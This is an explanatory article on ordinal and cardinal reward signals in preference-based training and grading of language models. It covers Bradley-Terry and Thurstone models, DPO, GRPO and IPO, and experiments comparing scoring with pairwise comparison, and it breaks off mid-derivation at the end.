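# Ordinal and cardinal reward signals in preference-based training and automated grading

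## Rankings, scores and where each enters training and grading

Developers use similar judgments of a language model's outputs to train the model and to grade the finished version. These judgments can provide an ordinal signal, which only ranks outputs from best to worst, or a cardinal signal, which also measures how much better one output is than another. The signal often changes from one form to the other between an annotator's first verdict and a model's published score. Each change discards information, adds an assumption, or does both.

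A grader might score four answers to a request to explain why the sky is blue, giving A a 9, B a 7, C a 6 and D a 2. Converting these scores to a ranking keeps only the order A, B, C, D, which is equivalent to six verdicts on pairs: A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The ranking no longer shows that B and C were nearly level while D was far behind. It also doesn't show how good the answers are overall, since four useless answers with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would produce the same ranking. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, note that a comparison can show that A beats B but not that both are bad.

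Squaring the scores gives 81, 49, 36 and 4. The order and all six pairwise verdicts stay the same, but the gaps between neighbouring scores change from 2, 1 and 4 to 32, 13 and 32. The gap between C and D was twice the gap between A and B, and now the two are equal. If the original scores conveyed only order, both lists describe the four answers equally well, and no decision should depend on the gaps in either.

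Some decisions do depend on them, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, define a model as a rule that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call such a rule a policy, and training shifts its probabilities. Suppose one policy produces A half the time and D half the time, while another alternates between B and C. On the original scores, the second policy has the higher average, 6.5 to 5.5. On the squared scores, both average 42.5. On the cubed scores (729, 343, 216 and 8), the first has the higher average, 368.5 to 279.5. The ranking of the four answers is the same in all three cases, so it cannot determine which policy is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a similar reversal to explain why expected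 values make no sense on purely ordinal numbers.

### Stevens's scales of measurement

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are four kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. The nominal scale is the most basic and uses numbers only as labels, as on football shirts, while the other three are relevant here.

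| Scale | Changes it allows | Example | Operations that keep their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function, such as squaring positive scores | Hardness of minerals | Sorting, taking the median |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Also subtracting, comparing gaps, averaging |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Also multiplying and dividing, as in "twice as long" |

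Stevens's criterion is that a statistic should still hold after every transformation the scale allows. The case at the median of a list stays there under any increasing function, but a case at the mean stays there only if the function is linear.

Doubling each of the four scores and adding 10 is a linear change of that kind, and it gives 28, 24, 22 and 14. The gaps are now 4, 2 and 8, so D still trails C by twice as much as B trails A, and the policy that alternates between B and C still has the higher average, 23 to 21. The change does not preserve ratios, since A's score was four and a half times D's and is now only double. A grader could call A "four and a half times as good" as D only if quality had a true zero, and it is hard to say what that would be for an explanation of the sky. Cardinal signals include both interval and ratio scales, but most arguments about training need only an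 interval scale.

Stevens ended with a practical test. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes the values, it is not even an interval scale. Whether a scale counts as interval therefore depends partly on its purpose. Squaring doesn't affect which of the four answers is best, since A wins either way, but it can change the choice between the two policies.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to give meaning to the gaps between scores. The grader chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with some probability and D otherwise, and the probability is adjusted until the grader is indifferent. If the scores of 9, 7 and 2 are cardinal, the point of indifference should be 5/7, or about 71%, because 7 lies five sevenths of the way from 2 to 9. The squared scores imply 45/77, about 58%. The grader's choice can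 therefore favour one set of numbers over the other, which no ranking of the four answers could do. The method assumes that people value a lottery by its average. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, two people can also give identical answers about every lottery while one of them cares far more about the outcome, so gaps that are meaningful for one annotator are not automatically comparable with another's.

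### Why a rating from 1 to 5 may be only ordinal

A pointwise score is a number that a grader gives to one output on its own. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. A pointwise score is not necessarily cardinal, nor is a pairwise comparison necessarily ordinal, because the way a grader gives a judgment does not determine what its numbers mean.

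Ratings may be only ordinal, even though they look cardinal because they are written as digits, which are easy to add and average. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason why the step from 5 to 6 should equal the step from 6 to 7. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal statistics for psychologists, give an example where the steps plausibly differ. Moving from "completely disagree" to "moderately disagree" may be a small change in a respondent's mind, while moving from "moderately disagree" to "moderately agree" changes disagreement to agreement.

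A grader's rating can be modeled as a hidden continuous opinion that thresholds cut into categories. Suppose the opinion runs from 0 to 100, and the rating switches from 1 to 2 at 10, from 2 to 3 at 30, from 3 to 4 at 80 and from 4 to 5 at 95. An answer that improves from 35 to 75 still gets a 3, while one that improves from 79 to 81 rises from 3 to 4. A second grader may put the thresholds elsewhere, so one person's 4 can be another's 3.

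The same doubt applies to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reprints two nearly identical judge prompts by Gera and colleagues. One sets a scale of 0 to 10 for how good a response is, but a few lines later gives the range as 1 to 10. The other offers the labels "Very Bad", "Bad", "Mediocre", "Good" and "Very Good". Few people would subtract "Bad" from "Good", and the numeric prompt gives no more guidance than the verbal one on how much better one rating should be than the next.

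Whitfill and Slocum want a scale on which one gain of 5 is worth exactly five gains of 1, and they reject ordinary ratings because a 1 out of 5 is not five times less good than a 5 out of 5. Their example sets a stricter requirement than they need, because "five times as good" requires a ratio scale, while trading one large gain against several small ones requires only that the gaps between scores be comparable. Ratings may still fail this weaker requirement, for the reason the thresholds illustrate.

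Averages of ratings can still be useful. Stevens thought means were strictly improper for most psychological scales, but he saw no good purpose in outlawing them, since they often led to fruitful results and were wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to using Stevens's typology of scales to guide data analysis. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a paper on automated grading of text, repeats the textbook warning against averaging ratings but suggests that the averages may be useful in practice anyway.

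Suppose that, for every grade, model A has at least as large a share of its answers at or above that grade as model B, and for some grade a larger share. Then A's average is higher under every order-preserving change of the numbers. When the distributions cross, as with the policy that mixes a 9 and a 2 and the one that mixes a 7 and a 6, which average is higher can depend on the numbers assigned to the grades.

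In pairwise comparisons, annotators can report preference strength, meaning how much better one output is than the other, as well as which output they prefer. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes an eight-point scale from the early development of Anthropic's Claude models. It runs from A far better to B far better with no middle option, so an annotator who sees no difference must still pick a side. A five-point version adds "about the same" in the centre, which lets the annotator record a tie. Ties also arise without such an option when two outputs receive the same score, as must happen at least once when eight answers are graded on a five-grade scale.

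Graded comparisons, such as "better" and "much better", need not be cardinal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats the grades as ordered categories and estimates the distance between them during training. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The dollar amount is cardinal if each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator. Since this question also compares two responses, pairwise questions can yield either ordinal or cardinal signals.

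### The label, the number and the update

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgments reach the policy through a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It stands in for human graders, who cannot read every answer the policy produces in training. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) outlines how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. The developers fine-tuned a language model, trained a reward model on human feedback, and then trained the language model to earn high rewards. According to the textbook, people are asked to compare outputs rather than score them directly because the reward values they assign tend to be inconsistent.

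The kind of label affects how the reward model learns. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers who have ratings can train the model to minimize the squared error between its scores and those ratings. Developers who have comparisons usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their hidden scores.

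Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the policy. The trained policy still defines an implicit reward, which is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference copy.

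In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage, which depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average. The advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers that answer's probability, and how strongly.

An LLM judge can provide rewards during training and grades afterwards. Liu and colleagues consider it the most common kind of generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text so that software can extract a score.

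The signal can therefore be ordinal or cardinal in three places: the annotator's label, the number the reward model or judge outputs, and the quantity the update uses. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on the mismatch between them. Annotators give an ordinal label by picking the better of two answers, and the reward model then outputs real numbers. The zero point of these numbers is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged (Lambert, *Reward Modeling*).

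If the rewards for the four answers, A to D, are 9, 7, 6 and 2, the group average is 6, so GRPO gives C an advantage of zero and its reward makes C neither more nor less likely. If the rewards are squared to 81, 49, 36 and 4, the average is 42.5, and C's reward makes it less likely because it is now below average. Choi and colleagues argue that a reward model mainly learns from pairwise comparisons which answer is better, and that the sizes of its rewards are too noisy and poorly calibrated to steer training. They use a rank transform, which replaces the real-valued rewards with fixed, equally spaced values from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. A to D receive 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2 whether the rewards were the original scores or their squares.

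The update still needs numbers, though, and those numbers imply distances between the ranks. The rank transform puts B as far above C as C is above D, although the rewards of B and C differed by 1 and those of C and D by 4. Stevens objected that rank-order correlation, which others considered suitable for ordinal data, likewise assumes equal intervals between successive ranks.

Other pipelines discard the size of the gap between scores earlier. Lambert cites UltraFeedback, a dataset whose creators paired high-rated completions with low-rated ones, and reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected". A pair rated 9 and 2 then looks the same as a pair rated 7 and 6.

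| Pipeline | Label from the annotator | Number emitted | Quantity in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with GRPO | Choice between two answers (ordinal) | Real-valued reward | Distance from the group average (cardinal) |
| Reward model with GOPO | Choice between two answers (ordinal) | Real-valued reward | Rank within the group (ordinal) |
| DPO on pairs made from ratings | Rating of each answer (ordinal, perhaps cardinal) | None; the reward is implicit | Which answer in the pair won (ordinal) |
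| Reward model fitted to willingness to pay | Dollar amount for an improvement (cardinal) | Real-valued reward | Average reward (cardinal) |

In grading, rankings and scores are used to compute a published statistic, not to update a model. An evaluator who averages a judge's ratings over several hundred answers treats them as interval data, which Katoch and colleagues say leaderboards do routinely. An evaluator who asks the judge for comparisons can publish a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a given opponent or pool of opponents. Counting wins requires no assumption about the gaps between grades, but a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

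## How comparisons are turned into numerical scores

A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons outputs numerical scores, although each label records only which answer won. The sizes of the gaps between scores come from disagreement among the labels. If every annotator preferred A to B and B to C, the labels would give only the order of the three answers. If 95% preferred A to B but only 60% preferred B to C, A's lead over B appears larger than B's lead over C. Two statistical models express this intuition as a formula.

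### Hidden scores and noisy choices

The older model comes from psychology. Thurstone proposed it in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer's perception of the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next, so Thurstone gave each specimen a fixed position on a hidden scale and assumed that perceptions vary around it in a bell curve. In each comparison, the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment but doesn't report by how much. Over many repetitions, the experimenter can use the share of wins to estimate the distance between the two positions relative to the spread of perceptions.

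In Thurstone's simplest case, perceptions of each specimen have the same spread, and the perception of one specimen does not influence the perception of the other. The gap between two specimens, measured in units of that spread, is then √2 times z, where z is the point on a standard bell curve with an area to its left equal to the share of comparisons the first specimen wins. A specimen that wins 75% of the time has a z of 0.67, so it leads by 0.95.

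Reward models usually rely on a variant that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths combined, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Developers write each strength as exp(r), where the score r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first item's strength then gives the form that Lambert derives:

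P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The last expression is the logistic function, written σ, of the gap between the two scores. Solving for the gap gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. A preference rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and a gap of ln 3, about 1.10. A rate of 99% means a gap of ln 99, about 4.6. At 100%, both the odds and the gap are infinite.

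| Share preferring A | Bradley-Terry gap | Thurstone gap | Bradley-Terry gap as a multiple of its 75% value | Thurstone gap as a multiple of its 75% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.37 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | – | – |

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models differ only in the noise they assume. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) describe this noise in terms of annotator bias. Each answer has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases for two answers follows some distribution. A logistic distribution gives Bradley-Terry and a normal distribution gives Thurstone. They attribute the preference for the logistic version to its better empirical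 fit and mathematical convenience.

The choice between the Bradley-Terry model and the simplest case of Thurstone's model makes little difference for win rates near 75% but a considerable difference near 100%. It is also hard to test which model fits better. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, while Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%. Telling these predictions apart would take roughly a thousand labels on each pair.

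### The logistic loss

Developers fit a reward model by choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of the labels' probabilities into a sum, and reversing the sign turns that sum into a loss to minimize. For one pair, the loss is −ln σ(g), where g is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.29 when the chosen answer's reward is 1.10 higher, and 1.39 when it is 1.10 lower.

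Suppose 100 annotators label the same pair and 75 choose A. The average loss is −0.75 ln σ(g) − 0.25 ln σ(−g), where g is now A's score minus B's. Its slope is σ(g) − 0.75, which is zero when σ(g) is 0.75, so the best-fitting gap is ln 3. If all 100 choose A, the slope is σ(g) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The size of the slope falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.01 at a gap of 4.6.

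### A free constant for every prompt

A developer can add a constant to every reward without changing any prediction, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. A developer could add 50 to the reward of every answer about the blue sky and subtract 20 from the reward of every answer about tax law, and the model would fit the labels just as well.

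Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They show that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy. Standard training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for moving away from the reference policy. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Adding a constant c to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies all these weights by exp(c/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

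Comparisons determine the difference in score between two answers only if some chain of comparisons connects them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the strength of these links connectivity. Without comparisons across prompts, no chain connects answers to different prompts. A trained network will still score those answers, but the relative level of their scores depends on the network's architecture and training, since no label directly constrains it.

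Preference labels constrain the unit of Bradley-Terry scores more than the zero point. Doubling every score raises a predicted preference rate of 75% to 90%, which can be checked against the labels. The model measures score gaps in units of annotator noise, so more careful annotators with the same opinions would produce larger gaps.

### Consistency and preference strength

Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people choose. Consistency often goes with preference strength, since people find it harder to distinguish answers of similar quality, but people can agree more about a minor difference than about an important one. Suppose 99 of 100 annotators prefer an answer to an otherwise identical one with a spelling mistake, but only 75 prefer an answer with the right dose of a drug to one with a dangerous dose, because the other 25 don't know the right dose. The spelling mistake then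 produces a score gap of 4.6, and the dangerous dose a gap of 1.1.

Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows that equal choice rates need not mean equal gaps, using a hypothetical example of three handwriting specimens. The spread of judges' opinions is 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.25 for C. B lies 1 unit above A and C lies 1.5 units above B, yet judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time. (Thurstone's printed equation has the ratio of the gaps upside down.) From the same choice rates, Bradley-Terry would make both gaps 0.90.

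In another of Thurstone's examples, B and C are equally good, but opinions of C vary more. Judges choose B over A 90 to 95% of the time and C over A only 70 to 80% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores calculated from rates of 90% and 75% put B 1.10 above C, but judges who compare B and C directly split evenly, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three rates. The same problem could arise in preference data when an unconventional poem divides readers more than a conventional poem that they like equally well on average.

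People may also compare something other than what the formula assumes. For agents that act over many steps, developers usually assume that annotators compare the total reward in two clips of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) argues that this assumption is flawed and proposes that annotators compare regret, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the general point that the training loss is underspecified until the developer supplies a model of how people choose. For language models, Whitfill and Slocum's data on willingness to pay are evidence against the logistic assumption.

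### Why noisy comparisons can identify more

However, if the noise model is right, noise helps show how far apart the scores are. The scores 9, 7, 6 and 2 for the blue-sky answers give the same ranking as their squares, but different win rates in noisy comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, the original scores imply that B beats C in 73% of comparisons. The squared scores put B ahead of C by 13, which implies that C wins about twice in a million comparisons.

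*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for agents that act in sequence. A reward function is partially identifiable when several functions fit even unlimited data equally well. If annotators' errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons of complete runs determine the total reward of each run up to a shared constant. If annotators can also compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, with no unknown constant.

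Annotators who never make mistakes reveal less about the reward, because their choices stay the same when every reward doubles and, in some environments, under any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues point out that when actions have uncertain outcomes, such data can be too ambiguous even to identify the best policy. The choice between the two blue-sky policies was an example.

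Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise and on having enough labels to know precisely how often each option in a pair is chosen. A developer who assumes the wrong form of noise will still get gaps between scores that look precise but may be wrong.

In practice, some labels are noiseless because software derives them from a known reward. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) notes that standard preference training treats a pair whose rewards differ by 0.01 exactly like a pair whose rewards differ by 10. Noiseless labels for the same pair never disagree, so the algorithm can't use disagreement to infer the size of the reward gap. The method therefore weights each pair's loss according to its normalized reward gap.

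### One label per pair

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone describes the ideal case as a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Reward models receive far less data. An answer typically appears in just one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 labels. According to Sun and colleagues, estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Leaderboards, which apply the same formula to whole models, have enough data. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model.

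A reward model can learn from pairs that are each labelled only once because it doesn't estimate each answer's score separately. The network represents each prompt and answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar texts, and computes the reward from that. Suppose that in 100 different pairs, one answer includes a worked example and the other doesn't, and the answer with the example wins 75 times. A network that can detect worked examples but no other relevant difference will learn a reward gap near 1.10 between the two kinds of answer.

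That gap could arise because annotators split three to one on every pair, or because they agree unanimously on every pair, with the worked example helping in 75 cases and hurting in the other 25. The labels look the same either way, but in the unanimous case the gap reflects the network's inability to tell the pairs apart, not human uncertainty. Thurstone saw a related risk in pooling many people's judgments, which he thought safe only if prejudices about particular features of the specimens did not split the group.

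Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, a network's estimated reward gaps approach the true ones as labels accumulate. Large gaps are the hardest to estimate. An error that moves a predicted preference rate from 50% to 50.9% changes the gap by 0.04, while an error of the same size, from 99% to 99.9%, changes it by 2.3. They conclude that annotators should compare answers with fairly similar rewards.

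Pukdee and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that wide gaps between scores make learning easier. In a synthetic experiment, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ranks before generating labels, which widened the narrowest gaps. The network then recovered the order more accurately, especially from small samples. The two results are compatible because close comparisons help to measure the size of a gap, while wide gaps make it easier to learn which item scores higher.

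Pukdee and colleagues also show that when no Bradley-Terry scores fit the data, training converges on the scores whose predicted choice rates come closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to collect. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time and in equally many comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. In their test with 131,072 synthetic comparisons, predicted choice rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data followed Bradley-Terry and by 6.6 points when they did not. More data could not remove the extra error.

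### The overfitting argument behind IPO

When each pair has only one label, its observed preference rate is either 0% or 100%, and the score gap that best fits that rate is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that this makes DPO prone to overfitting.

Under the optimal policy, a reward gap of g multiplies the ratio between two answers' reference probabilities by exp(g/β). For any finite gap, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. For an infinite gap, the rejected answer's probability is zero whatever β is, so the penalty has no effect. This can happen even when the true preference is not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B, three random annotators will all choose A about half the time. When they do, a policy that fits their labels perfectly will never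 produce B.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model protects the policy from overfitting the preference labels because, in practice, the reward model underfits them and keeps the gaps between its scores finite. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. DPO lacks this protection because it fits the policy directly to the labels.

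Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the log-odds in the objective with the preference probability. Raising a preference rate from 89% to 99% adds 2.50 to the log-odds, about six times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, but IPO gives equal weight to both improvements. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no answer can gain an unlimited advantage. In practice, IPO trains the policy so that the log-ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities, measured relative to the reference, approaches a fixed target of 1/(2β). Its squared-error loss penalizes overshooting that target. If two answers start out equally probable and everyone prefers the first, IPO gives the first a probability of 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10, while DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

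The experiments used only three possible actions and one label for each pair. DPO drove the winning action's probability to 1 at every penalty strength, and IPO did not. This confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much harm it does in language models, where networks pool information across pairs and developers can stop training early.

IPO also makes cardinal assumptions. It treats each percentage point of preference as equally valuable. The spelling mistake, at 49 points above an even split, would count about twice as much as the dangerous dose, at 25 points above, compared with about four times as much under Bradley-Terry.

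### Whether order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether the gaps between a reward model's scores need to be meaningful. They propose aiming for order consistency, which means that the reward model gives the higher score to whichever answer is truly better. They also relax the assumption about annotator noise, requiring only that annotators become more accurate as the true difference in quality grows, whatever the shape of the curve.

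Their argument applies to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Changing the rewards without changing their order does not affect which answer is picked. Best-of-N sampling therefore does not require Bradley-Terry, and they offer a simpler method that splits each comparison into a winning answer and a losing answer, trains an ordinary classifier to predict from one answer alone whether it won, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

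The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models provided the labels in place of human annotators, with simulated mistakes. The learned reward models were then used to pick the best of 500 answers. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models and were less affected by wrong labels, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Bradley-Terry models fell behind at higher error rates even though the simulated mistakes followed the logistic curve that they assume.

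But best-of-N selection uses only order, so the experiment could not detect any harm from distorted gaps. Sun and colleagues ruled out testing with reinforcement learning, where the gaps do matter, because fine-tuning a language model for every setup would have taken too many resources. With β at 1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy produces B 2.7 times as often as C under the original blue-sky scores, and more than 400,000 times as often under the squared ones. So order consistency, though enough for picking the best answer from a list, is not enough for an algorithm that averages rewards or weighs them against a penalty.

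### Reading a reward gap

Suppose a Bradley-Terry reward model gives two answers to the same prompt rewards of 3.2 and 2.1. The gap of 1.1 predicts that the first answer would win about three comparisons in four, if the annotators and comparisons resembled those in training. A developer can test this prediction by collecting new labels for many pairs with gaps near 1.1 and counting how often the higher-scoring answer wins. If the first answer's reward rose to 4.3, the gap would double and the predicted share of wins would rise to 90%, but this would not mean that the difference in quality had doubled.

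A reward of 3.2 does not indicate an answer's quality on its own, and an answer to another prompt with a reward of 1.5 may be better. Gaps between rewards for answers to the same prompt are easier to compare across prompts, since the arbitrary constant added to each prompt's rewards cancels, but a wider gap indicates a stronger preference only if annotators are equally noisy on both prompts.

Wide gaps do not guarantee accuracy either. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of several public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, had an average gap of 10.8 and ordered 74.0% of the pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP had a smaller average gap of 8.8 but ordered 78.4% correctly, because its training comparisons were better connected to the test pairs.

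## Noise and information in a single rating or comparison

A developer can sort scores into a ranking but can't recover the scores from a ranking, which is a reason to collect scores, though not necessarily in every case.

The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, supports this argument. No operation on data can add information about what the data measure. Sorting is such an operation, so the best estimate from the sorted scores can't be more accurate than the best estimate from the scores themselves.

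The theorem applies only to comparisons computed from scores. An annotator who looks at two answers together and picks one may never have scored either. If that direct judgment is less noisy than the difference between two separate scores, it can contain information that the scores lack. Experiments are needed to determine whether people compare more accurately than they score.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

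Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven crowdsourced tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. In one, people gave a number for every item, such as the percentage of a box that a circle filled. In the other, people saw items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same person was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Product taglines and image-search results have no correct scores, so for those tasks "error" means how often people disagreed with each other.

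In the 2014 paper, comparing produced fewer errors on every task: 6% against 18% for circles, 17% against 46% for distances between cities, and 29% against 31% for taglines. It was also faster, at 84 seconds against 305 for the distances. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised figures:

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
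|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

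Comparing still beats scoring on six of the seven tasks, but by only 2 to 4 points on four of those six. Its lead on the distance task is no longer dramatic, and scoring is now slightly ahead on the tagline task.

The circle task, which has the widest margin, put scores at an unusual disadvantage. *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs* (Shah, Bradley and colleagues, 2013) reported circle sizes for an earlier run, and these imply that nearly all the circles covered between 3% and 7% of the box. A person who answered in whole percentages had about five numbers to use for 25 circles, and about 16% of the pairs of scores tied. The times also need careful interpretation because they are medians for a whole task rather than for each answer. If each item appeared in only one pair, people who compared items gave half as many answers as people who scored them, which would explain most of the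 time they saved.

The test favored scores in one respect. Both scores in a converted pair came from the same person, so a habit of scoring high or low cancelled out. When different people score different answers, differences in their leniency add noise that this experiment didn't measure.

Converting scores to comparisons also discards the size of the gaps between scores, so Shah and colleagues ran another test that kept the full scores. They repeatedly drew five people from each group and estimated the items' true values from their answers. For the piano notes, the average squared error was 0.444 from comparisons and 0.508 from scores. For the spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from scores. Both differences are small compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons recovered the order better, ranking about 76% of pairs of notes correctly, against 65% for scores.

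For the distances, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores, but this result is doubtful. The pooled scores put only about 54% of pairs in the right order. That is consistent with the original error rate of 46% for individual scores but hard to reconcile with the revised rate of 20%, and the 2015 paper repeats the pooled figures unchanged.

### Why the noise levels decide

A score can take many values and a comparison only two, so it isn't obvious how much less noisy a comparison must be to make up for this. Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about d items and n judgments, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. Each score is the item's true quality plus noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σc. Each comparison reports the sign of the true difference plus noise with standard deviation σo. The minimax risk is the expected squared error of the best estimation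 method in the case that is worst for it. Per item, it is:

- for scores, σc² × d/n
- for comparisons, between 0.0008κ × σo² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σo² × d/n

The formula for scores is the variance of an average. With 20 items and 200 scores, each item gets 10 scores, and the risk is σc²/10. In the formula for comparisons, κ depends on how far apart the items' qualities can be relative to the noise. If all qualities lie between −B and B, κ = Φ(2B/σo) × [1 − Φ(2B/σo)], where Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x.

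Since κ doesn't depend on d or n, the two formats improve at the same rate. Doubling the number of judgments halves the risk in both, and doubling the number of items doubles it. Collecting more data therefore doesn't change which format is better, and the choice depends on the noise levels and the spread of the items.

The theorem's constants are so loose that it barely narrows down where the crossover lies. κ is never more than 1/4, so the upper bound for comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower bound. Even in the most favourable case, scores must be about nine times as noisy as comparisons before the bounds guarantee that comparing is better, and comparisons must be about 71 times as noisy as scores before they guarantee that scoring is better. Most real tasks probably fall between these two thresholds. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized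 Pairwise Comparisons*.

### How much information a comparison keeps

Suppose two annotators compare the same pair of answers, and each perceives the true difference between the answers plus normal noise. One reports the perceived difference as a number, and the other reports only its sign. Fisher information measures how much each report reveals about the true difference. With many reports, the variance of the best estimate is 1 divided by their total information.

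If z is the true difference divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, the sign keeps this share of the information:

φ(z)² / {Φ(z) × [1 − Φ(z)]}

When the answers are equally good, z is 0, φ(0)² is 1/(2π), and the denominator is 1/4, so the share is 2/π, or about 64%.

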